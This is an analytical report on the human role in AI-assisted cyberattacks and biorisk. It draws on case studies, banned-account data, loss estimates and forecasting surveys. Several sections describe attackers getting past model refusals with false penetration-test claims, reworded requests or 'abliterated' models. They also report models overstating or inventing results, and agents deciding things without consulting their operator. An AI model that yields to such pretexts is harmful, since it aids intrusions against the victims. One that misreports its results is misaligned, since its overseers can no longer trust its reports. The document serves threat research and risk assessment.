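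That control is weaker when an attacker uses a model whose weights anyone can download. Forum members turned to such models, though they found them slower and less useful than the leading hosted ones. A harness is separate from the model it directs, so an attacker who loses access to one model may be able to connect the same harness to another. Blackhole declined when its author could no longer update it. But anyone with a copy of an open-source harness can maintain it, and it may work better just because its user has switched to a better model.

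## What did the humans do in known AI-assisted attacks?

Criminals seldom explain how they divided the work with an AI model, but using one leaves unusually full records. The company that runs a hosted model can see what a customer asked for, and a coding agent saves its sessions on the computer where it runs. Investigators have used both kinds of record to reconstruct several attacks, sometimes prompt by prompt. The records show much less of what operators did elsewhere, such as testing a stolen password by hand or looking for someone to buy it.

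### A professional team and its approval points

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations in several countries. The company named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that it was well funded, professionally organised and sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

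The group had built its own software around Claude Code. The software divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and kept track of progress over several days. Most of the hacking tools were standard and open-source. The group's programmers had put their effort into connecting these tools to the model.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose each target and told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. After that, they mainly decided at set points whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further in, and which data to take and keep.

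| Part of the attack | Claude's work | People's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes to review the findings and approve the attack |
| Searching a database and copying it | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes to review the findings and approve what to take |

At the midpoints of these ranges, people accounted for 4–5% of the time. The experienced testers in Yu and colleagues' network trial were much busier, typically stepping in every 11 minutes. But the time people spend is a poor measure of their importance. A reviewer who spends five minutes rejecting a plan that would have alerted the victim may determine whether the attack succeeds.

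Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were already public. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic says this is still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Given the need for checking, the human share of the work was probably larger than the 80–90% figure implies. Anthropic based the figure on the volume, speed and pattern of activity, and it could see only what happened in Claude, so it would have missed any checking that people did with other tools. "Tactical work" also presumably excludes the weeks or months that somebody spent building the software. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins, and the figure would leave out their work too.

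Nobody outside Anthropic can easily test its account, because the report doesn't name the victims or publish technical traces that other investigators could look for. Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this campaign is weak evidence for it because well-funded professionals ran it.

### An amateur with a stolen copy of Claude

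Better evidence about less experienced attackers emerged in June 2026. One of them had broken into a server and was using it to attack other targets. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working folder, and gave it to the security researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the folder held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, along with evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

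In the attack described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker mostly used Claude, often giving it only a vague instruction such as "recon this". Claude then researched the target's exposed services, looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked whether it had worked and collected data. The researchers concluded that the attacker "did not need to be an expert operator".

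He did need a cover story, so he described his requests as part of an authorised penetration test. Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex raised one across all those sessions, or about one per 100 sessions. He usually got past them by rewording the request. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation old by then, which may have made them more willing to help. OALABS still opposes stricter refusals because honest security testers describe their work in the same words.

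The attacker also supplied the AI, by stealing it. His copy of Claude had belonged to a web developer whose server he compromised on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later he copied the entire server to one he controlled. According to OALABS, he and the developer were using the same installation for a time. His folder also contained other stolen copies, so he probably did this routinely.

That habit is a reason to be careful with the word "low-skilled". Someone who repeatedly hijacks other people's AI agents and runs them from a chain of servers has learned something about breaking in, even if Claude helped him do it. A vague prompt doesn't prove ignorance, since an expert with a capable agent might also type only two words. His poor efforts to protect himself are better evidence that he was an amateur. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn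 profile. Later, while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

The operator may not have made any money. After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth, and in one session it ranked several victims by value in a document titled "Goldmine". He then asked how to profit from the data. Most of the policy violations occurred at this stage, but he eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling access. Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms he carried out any of them successfully. He could have sold data without telling Claude, but he had shown it his résumé, so he would perhaps have mentioned a sale too.

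Fourteen companies is a large number for an amateur, but it doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded, because an attacker who doesn't care whom he hits can try many organisations and keep the ones that are badly protected. GTG-1002 chose its targets for their intelligence value, which is harder.

### One operator, twelve agents

In November 2026, the security company Acronis described a single operator in Taiwan who had tried to automate nearly everything. The operator had built BOSSAI, a system of 12 AI agents with separate but overlapping roles. Some agents maintained the equipment, others scanned for weaknesses, attacked or wrote reports, and some were idle, according to *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026).

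Acronis' *BOSSAI* counts hundreds of targets in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. The confirmed break-ins were at universities and emergency services, where the attacker took medical and personal data. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that organisations in three countries lost data. Agents let one person attempt far more attacks than would be possible by hand, but most attempts don't seem to have produced anything.

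This operator had experience with AI, and Acronis compares the system to those that many professionals are trying to build for their own jobs. Yet the operator had much more trouble with refusals than the amateur did. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several replied with requests for proof that the work was legal and stopped when they received none. Chinese models with downloadable weights also refused, and some of their refusals included lectures on cyber law.

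The operator then switched to "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and ran them on local hardware. These models were less capable, and the hardware limited them further. The safeguards didn't stop the campaign, but they forced the attacker to use worse tools. Acronis points out that the operator never tried forging a letter of permission, so it is uncertain whether the safeguards would have withstood a better lie.

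The agents had instructions not to bother the operator, and they followed them too strictly. For instance, they passed over a Honduran military base without asking because they judged it to be outside the scope of the work. The operator presumably would have wanted to know about it, but had no chance to correct the decision. GTG-1002's members could correct decisions like this one at their approval points, which took them a few minutes each.

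The operator's attention was in short supply. Acronis found that the 12 agents produced more data than one person could easily handle, and that the weaker models tended to invent results when they had a lot of material to process.

Taiwanese authorities have identified three suspects, and detained two of them, in an inquiry into stolen ambulance data that was allegedly sold to funeral homes. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) links the inquiry to BOSSAI. If the link is right and the allegation is true, the most profitable human contribution may have been knowing that funeral homes would pay for early notice of emergencies. Acronis could only presume that the operator wanted money.

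### What attackers' own prompts reveal about skill

A single case can't show how much the operator's skill matters, so in August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, compared many attackers to try to find out. Its researchers used prompt logs and other files that the attackers' AI tools had left behind. They concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. These are some of the cases.

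| Operator | What the person brought | What the model did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service attacker | A clear aim and, apparently, control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs | Wrote the attack software | The person couldn't fix faults, and the model began to object |
| Bulk mailer | Good knowledge of email and tens of millions of records | Built and ran the mailing system | Messages failed an authentication check throughout, and statistics were often wrong |
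| French-speaking credential thief | Experience of running intrusions and a list of 9,180 hosts | Helped turn public research into an automated collection tool | Some features didn't work, and the tool mislabelled flaws |
| Portuguese-speaking tester | Some security knowledge and a set of websites | Ran more than 500 commands and wrote tools | It tried about 1.9 million passwords on one site without success |
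| Chinese-speaking operator | A goal, some credentials and occasional hints | Took more than 4,200 actions and found private camera recordings | It failed to take over a server |

Most of these people were weak programmers, but several knew another subject well. Cisco Talos rates the bulk mailer as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator and at best an intermediate developer. This person often gave instructions as short as "u do it" and showed little interest in the code. But when a report listed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, the mailer knew that a perfect delivery rate was unrealistic and told the model to find the mistake. In much of the remaining work, the model repaired faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

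The mailer and the French-speaking thief both resemble the skilled operator in the invented four-stage example. The thief could run an intrusion but probably couldn't have devised the attack code alone, and took files from 54 targets. If all 54 were on the list of 9,180 hosts, the thief succeeded against about 0.6% of them. That rate is low for a careful spy but may be enough for a thief who can scan thousands of machines automatically.

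People who brought neither kind of skill did worse. One person who hoped to earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies asked the model for critical bugs of every type at once and told it to use as little computing as possible. When the results disappointed, the person told it to "be creative" but didn't suggest where to look. Cisco Talos thinks such reports are probably of little value and that the people who submit them couldn't answer questions about them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that novices generally struggled to get further than creating the tools for an attack.

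Skilled people could do much of their work before the attack began. The makers of Hephaestus, a private attack toolkit, divided a campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 playbooks for them. The toolkit could then run an attack from reconnaissance to lasting access without human action. Cisco Talos found evidence of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia. A count of human interventions during such an attack would be zero, even though the result depended on human planning.

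The conclusion about skill is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. The researchers judged how skilled each person was from the same files that showed how well the project had gone, so a talented attacker whose tool failed for some other reason might look like a novice. The sample also includes only people whose logs researchers obtained, which probably leaves out the most careful. Some people in the sample may not have been criminals. The Portuguese-speaking tester, for example, had documents consistent with legitimate consultancy.

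Finding AI on the same server doesn't prove that it contributed to the crime, either. A Turkish-speaking operator had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency at once and was receiving payments. The operator used AI constantly to manage servers and fix code. But the recovered conversations don't connect AI to the mining software, so Cisco Talos couldn't say that AI had helped create or spread it.

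Safeguards did little in most of these cases. Models often complied once attackers claimed to own the target or to have permission, so attackers rarely needed elaborate tricks. The denial-of-service attacker's model eventually resisted, but only after delivering the basic software. When a Spanish-speaking attacker's first model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which took data on more than 1,300 users from an app. That model worked quickly and well, unlike the ones the BOSSAI operator had to settle for, so losing access to the leading models hurts some attackers more than others. Biasini, the Cisco researcher, told Axios he had hoped for a bit more protection, but acknowledged that models also have to support people who look for flaws for a living.

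### When the attack is physical

In violent attacks, the known role of AI has been much smaller. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Six days later, the Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. The sheriff called the use of AI a game-changer, and the police released some of Livelsberger's questions about explosives, ammunition and fireworks.

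The chatbot answered questions, and Livelsberger did everything else. He decided to attack, rented the vehicle, bought the materials, assembled them and drove to the hotel. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already available on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. An official from the federal agency that investigates explosives said the device was less sophisticated than one might expect from someone with his military experience.

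On this evidence, it's doubtful that AI added much beyond a web search. OpenAI's statement doesn't fully settle the question, because public information can still be hard to find or understand. A chatbot can answer someone's exact question and any follow-ups, while a search engine leaves them to choose between pages. That might have saved Livelsberger some time. To show that it did more, investigators would need to find something he had failed to learn by other means, or an answer that changed his plan. Neither the police nor OpenAI has published such evidence. His military background also makes it hard to treat him as a novice whom a chatbot made capable.

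The May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, raises the same problem, although the device was far more powerful. It killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. In a June criminal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, the FBI said Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research explosives. It accused Park of shipping Bartkus a large quantity of a chemical for making explosives. Park had also stayed with Bartkus for about two weeks, and the FBI said they had experimented together in Bartkus's garage. Park died in custody before any trial, so no court tested these claims.

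If the FBI's account is right, Bartkus had a human helper, Park, who could supply materials and work beside him, which a chatbot could not do. The chatbot may have provided information he needed, but to establish that, an investigator would have to separate its contribution from Park's, from what Bartkus had read elsewhere, and from what the two men learned by experimenting.

### Which human contributions recur

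The table compares the best-documented cases using the six things that a person can bring to a model.

| Contribution | GTG-1002 | The 14-company amateur | BOSSAI | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | People | Person | Person | Person |
| Planning | People designed the process, and Claude worked out most steps | Mostly Claude | The person designed the roles, and the agents worked out most steps | Person |
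| Judging results | People, at approval points | Little sign of it | Mostly the agents | Person |
| Access and money | People | Person, largely by theft | Person | Person |
| Physical action | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Person |
| Persistence | Largely the software | Person, over many sessions | Largely the agents | Person |

Intent and access were the only things that people supplied in every known attack. Operators of hosted models usually also had to give the model a reason to cooperate. This was necessary only because companies train the models to refuse, not because the models lacked ability. It took hardly any skill, and both a state-sponsored team and an amateur succeeded by falsely claiming to have permission. The BOSSAI operator could not persuade the models, so he or she replaced them.

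The unskilled operators managed without much knowledge of how their targets worked, without writing code, and often without planning the individual steps. The amateur could abandon a difficult company and try another, while the participants in Yu and colleagues' trial all had to attack the same network, so his success doesn't necessarily contradict the trial's finding that people mattered most for planning. Choosing easy targets can partly replace the ability to direct an attack on a hard one.

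A lack of judgment caused them more trouble. The bug hunter couldn't tell a valuable finding from a worthless one, and the denial-of-service attacker couldn't repair software without understanding it. The bulk mailer's case shows that this judgment doesn't require programming skill, as long as the person knows what a good result looks like.

Making money from an attack may be harder still. GTG-1002 could pass its access to colleagues who had a use for it. The amateur had data from 14 companies and a ranked list of what it might be worth, but no confirmed buyer. Customers of exploit kits had the same difficulty ten years earlier. Even when an AI model suggests extortion, the operator still has to collect the ransom.

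Poor concealment also recurs in these cases, partly because of how they were discovered. OALABS learned about the amateur only because he ran his agents on a stranger's server, and Talos relied on logs that other attackers had left behind. Someone who made the same 14 break-ins from a private machine, and asked a friend instead of an AI to review the résumé, might not appear in any report.

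## How do measured gains translate into harm?

The attackers in these cases used AI, but some of them might have done as much harm without it. Trials measure how much AI improves people's skill, but not how many people would use that skill to attack anyone or how much damage they would do.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats the yearly harm from one type of cyberattack as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Trials usually measure only the chance of success. If AI raises that chance by 50% and changes nothing else, harm also rises by 50%. If it raises all four factors by 50%, harm rises about fivefold. But if AI raises only the chance of success by 50% and the police respond to the extra attacks by arresting a third of the attackers,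 harm stays the same.

### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's records cover far more attackers than the logs that investigators recover one server at a time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample probably favours people who asked Claude for a lot of help. It also leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch and anyone who used only other companies' models.

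About two-thirds of these attackers used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the attacker seems to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the impact that investigators observed or thought possible. They chose addition because they wanted to notice cases in which one part was missing, such as an inexperienced user who produces a dangerous piece of attack code by accident, or someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero for any part makes the whole score zero.

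Adding the parts of the score can rank attackers differently from multiplying them. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally. Someone who scores 0.9 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact gets 60 out of 100 by addition and 0 by multiplication. Someone who scores 0.5 on all three gets 50 by addition and 12.5 by multiplication. Addition ranks the first person higher even though their attack can't currently succeed. This ranking is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will work, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

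The share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rose by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a moderate shift. Attackers did ask for somewhat more help with work inside networks they had already entered, and somewhat less with phishing. But Guru and colleagues say better detection may also have contributed. An investigator who finds more evidence about an attacker may score the attacker higher, even if the attacker's behaviour hasn't changed.

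### Does the attacker's skill matter?

The researchers also compared each attacker's technical skill with the rest of the attacker's score and found a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an attacker used was also a weak guide to skill or risk. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). GTG-1002, the espionage group, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers used.

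This seems to conflict with Cisco Talos's conclusion that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. But Talos looked at how well the attackers' projects worked, while Anthropic scored how worrying they were. A novice who asks for help with a dangerous technique but fails to use it can still get a high score from Anthropic.

The correlation may also be lower in this sample than among all people who try to misuse Claude. The sample was less likely to include people with little skill who made feeble requests, and leaving out people who are low on both measures usually weakens a correlation.

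### The public record of attacks

Miessler, who counted the hacking harnesses, also keeps a list of attacks in which AI use is known or credibly suspected, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026). On 17 November 2026, it contained 289 attacks. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, acted semi-autonomously in 67, and ran 25 on its own.

| Year | Attacks listed | AI assisted a person | AI was semi-autonomous or ran the attack |
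|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 |

The list grades the evidence that AI was used, rating 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers as sources.

These are counts of published reports, as the site warns, and reporting has changed along with the attacks. AI companies and security firms now look for AI in attacks and have good reason to publicise what they find. If criminals had carried out 1,000 attacks with AI in each of the last two years, and the share publicly reported had risen from 8% to about 18%, the list would show the same growth from 80 to 177. Attacks run by an agent may be especially easy to identify because agents tend to leave logs, while someone who asks a chatbot two questions before a break-in may leave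 no sign of it on the victim's network.

Under-reporting affects the list too, because many firms keep attacks quiet. Regulators have begun to require some firms to disclose incidents, but Hajizada and Moore note in *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting* that researchers have largely neglected whether firms comply.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm. Each entry is one operation, so a campaign against 30 organisations counts the same as a single fraudulent phone call. All five entries for 2023 involved faked voices or faces, which have little to do with the hacking skills that trials measure. Some later entries are failed attempts.

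To measure uplift, researchers would need to compare these attackers with similar ones who had no AI, and neither source includes such a group. Anthropic's study can show which tasks attackers hand to a model and how those tasks change over time. But an attacker who delegates a task they used to do themselves may save time without becoming more likely to succeed. Miessler's list is good evidence that attacks run largely by AI happen, and that none were on record before 2025. It can't show whether the total number of attacks has risen, because criminals who take up AI may have stopped using older methods.

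### Looking for AI in the losses

If AI had greatly increased the harm from cybercrime, the increase might appear in the money people lose. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, about $4.3 billion (26%) more than the year before (Knutsson, 2026, *Cybercrime losses near $21B*). The largest specific figure for AI is the $632 million lost to AI investment scams (Chowdhury, 2026, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*). Even if there had been no such scams in 2024, they would account for only about 15% of the rise. *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (Sohail, 2026) puts all AI-related fraud against American consumers at close to $1 billion.

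Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so these figures may substantially undercount AI-related losses. They may also include money that scammers would have stolen without AI. Most victims never report their losses. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives a total about seven times the FBI's.

In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 earlier estimates to try to establish a worldwide baseline for the cost of cybercrime. They put it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $200 billion of this is individuals' losses, another $200 billion is businesses' losses and repairs, and the rest is spending on protection.

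An increase of 20% would add $100 billion a year, roughly the level of damage that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect an increase of that size directly. Their figure for businesses starts from a British survey in which fewer than 80 large firms reported costs. They multiply the cost of each firm's worst incident by three to allow for its other incidents, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to cover the rest of the world.

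If one of those multipliers is wrong, repeating the survey in the same way would still show the correct percentage change. But with so few large firms, one very expensive attack could move the total more than AI does. Researchers would also have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed that year. The total includes the cost of defence, so it would rise if fear of AI led companies to buy more protection, whether or not attacks increased.

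Smaller thresholds are even harder to check. A California law on AI safety uses a threshold of $1 billion, which AI would reach by raising global damages by 0.2%. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people fraud gangs employ. A standing panel of experts would then estimate the combined effect.

### Modelling the risk instead

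Nobody can measure AI's effect directly from the losses, so some researchers estimate it from the factors that make up the risk. SaferAI, a research organisation, applied its four-factor model, described above, to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated risk rose for seven of the nine, most of all for phishing. It fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder the attackers.

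The results did not show AI consistently helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors explained most of the increase in every scenario, so a trial that measures only the chance of success could miss much of the change in harm.

Nine human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts. When they gave Claude the human experts' scenario as well, it predicted a much smaller increase in risk than the humans had, in places by a factor of more than ten. The risk model also leaves out how defenders would respond and assumes that attackers can get past AI companies' safeguards. Its developers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

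Such estimates also depend on how well tests represent real attacks. SaferAI used scores on sets of hacking problems. Other researchers use practice networks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cautions that results from practice networks don't directly estimate the success of real cybercrime, though they may be the best public evidence available.

### One missing skill and a very large attack

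Computer worms offer a rare historical case in which attackers suddenly gained a skill they had lacked. A worm spreads from machine to machine by itself, and the hard part of building one is finding a flaw that lets it take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published code developed by the US National Security Agency that exploited such a flaw. Within two months, attackers had used it in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

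States have been behind the major worms of recent years, so the leak doesn't prove that amateurs would have released worms too. But individual hackers regularly released them between 1998 and 2005, when software was easier to attack. This suggests that many amateurs since then have lacked the ability rather than the willingness.

Halstead and Righetti asked small groups of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what would happen if AI supplied this skill. In the scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop such attack code within three months, using a model without safeguards that anyone could download. The figures are the median answers for 2026. The chances without the new ability are calculated from the reported ratios.

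| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, without the new ability | 12% | 5% |
| The same chance with it | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without the new ability | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage with it | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti think the estimates of damage without the new ability are implausible, because they are about ten times what history suggests. They rely more on their own risk model, which combines attackers' capability, their willingness and the likely damage. It implies that AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in damage from the first major worm. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos models made AI much better at developing attack code. The median forecasts for when AI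 would reach the level in the scenario were 2029 and 2031, which Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

Attacks on some targets would require far more than one extra skill. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on attacks against the American power grid. A catastrophe there would mean a roughly week-long blackout for about 100 million people, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Even a large gain in hacking skill could still leave such an attack out of reach.

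### From the laboratory to an outbreak

For biology there are no yearly losses to examine, so researchers have to rely on forecasts. Parry and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the results of Active Site's eight-week trial with beginners. In the trial, 6.6% of people without AI and 5.2% of those with it completed the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%.

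The superforecasters came closest to the actual completion rates but expected AI to double the rate. The virologists expected AI to raise it by only a third, so they were slightly less wrong about the relative uplift. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

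The respondents then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. In one version, 25% of beginners with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it.

| Beginners with AI who complete the core tasks | Median chance of a large outbreak | Success compared with the first row | Outbreak risk compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | – | – |
| 25% | 0.7% | 5 times | 2.3 times |
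| 50% | 1.3% | 10 times | 4.3 times |

### Why harm grows less than skill

One likely reason is that beginners account for only part of the risk. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidents, such as laboratory leaks, and deliberate releases by trained scientists or governments. If beginners contribute 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% and AI multiplies that by five, their contribution becomes 0.5 points. Adding the other 0.2 points gives the 0.7% that the respondents predicted. A tenfold gain gives 1.2%, close to their prediction of 1.3%. The respondents didn't supply this breakdown, so it is only one way to explain their answers.

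The other stages of an attack do not necessarily shrink the ratio between the chance of success with AI and the chance without it. A beginner who can make a virus must still produce enough of it and release it, and AI may help little with either. But if the stages are independent, the low chances at those stages lower both figures equally and cancel out of the ratio, as in the invented four-stage example. The ratio shrinks only if people who need AI to get through the laboratory work are worse at the remaining stages than those who would have managed without it. That seems likely, since the second group can already solve hard problems unaided.

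The effect would probably also be smaller outside the trial, because a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, and the model might refuse to help.

Harm could also grow faster than skill. If an attack becomes five times more likely to succeed, people who had dismissed the idea as hopeless might try it, and the number of attackers would rise too. A trial can't measure the increase in attackers, because researchers decide how many people take part.

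Experts in an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, expected a larger effect. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was also 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The larger rise may reflect this wider set of abilities. However, these experts were judging what models could do, whereas Parry's respondents were judging what beginners had achieved with them, and the Active Site trial found a wide gap between the two.

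Even the smaller increase would matter. If every large outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, raising the yearly chance from 0.3% to 0.7% would add 400 expected deaths a year. But researchers are unlikely to learn which figure is right any time soon by counting outbreaks, because a 0.3% risk means one such outbreak about every 330 years on average, and a 0.7% risk means one about every 140 years.

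## Does the human still matter as models improve?

Estimates of the harm people could do with AI depend on how much the people still contribute, which may be less with newer models. Reverse engineering offers a rare chance to measure this change, because researchers have given AI agents the same two programs that novices and experts analysed in a study by Basque and colleagues.

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, tested nine models, each working alone, on two programs. One program imitates a server that takes commands over a network, and the other manages encrypted files. Each model made five attempts at each program, with the same analysis software and rules as the human participants. Another AI model then checked each written solution for seven points. In a sample of 200 checks, it agreed with human markers 94.5% of the time.

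The table gives average scores out of 7. The people are the 48 participants in the earlier trial, ranked on each program by points earned per minute.

| Who analysed the program | Server program | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
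| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Three other models | 0.0–0.2 | 2.0–2.4 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the top ten people on both programs. The models took about 11 minutes on each, while the people averaged 75 minutes on the server program and 47 on the file manager. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, although running the model takes far more computing power than an ordinary computer has.

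### What it means to match the top ten

An ordinary significance test can easily miss a real difference when the study is small. Doria and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than a chosen margin, in this case one point.

The test was applied to single models and to groups. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together averaged 0.43 points below the top people on the file manager. Allowing for chance, the true shortfall could plausibly have been as large as 0.92 points, still under one point, so the group passed. On the server program, the group was 1.5 points behind and failed, entirely because of Gemini's low score.

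One point is a generous margin on a seven-point scale, since a model could miss something that every top person found and still pass. The three models that passed hardly needed it, since none averaged more than 0.1 points below the top people on either program, and all three were at least 0.5 points ahead on the file manager. The human standard may also be higher than it looks, because the paper describes the top ten as unassisted but the ranking covers all 48 participants, about half of whom had AI help on any given program.

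The main limitation is that the programs are small. Each has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code, so an agent can read nearly all of it once and keep it in its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. On the server program, only 8% of the strong agents' function views were repeat visits, compared with 86% of the people's. This approach fails when a program is too big for the window. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs against a window of a million tokens (word fragments). The share that were too big ranged from 1.9% of Linux system programs to 39.1% of Windows applications.

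The programs' source code was also public before some of the models finished training, so the models may have seen it. The seven points exclude an eighth, which the earlier trial awarded for a fully correct solution. A high score therefore shows good understanding of a small program, but it doesn't show the ability to produce a working attack on a large one.

### From assistant to main worker

Basque and colleagues ran their trial in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o, and concluded that AI worked best as an assistant and was "not a replacement" for the analyst. Nobody had those models attempt the whole task alone, so we can't calculate how much the person contributed. But in the new comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did no better than the people in the middle of the ranking, while models available a year later matched the people at the top.

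Doria and colleagues didn't test people working with the newer models, but a person could have added little. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 out of 7 on the server program, so even a perfect partner could have raised its average by only 0.2 points.

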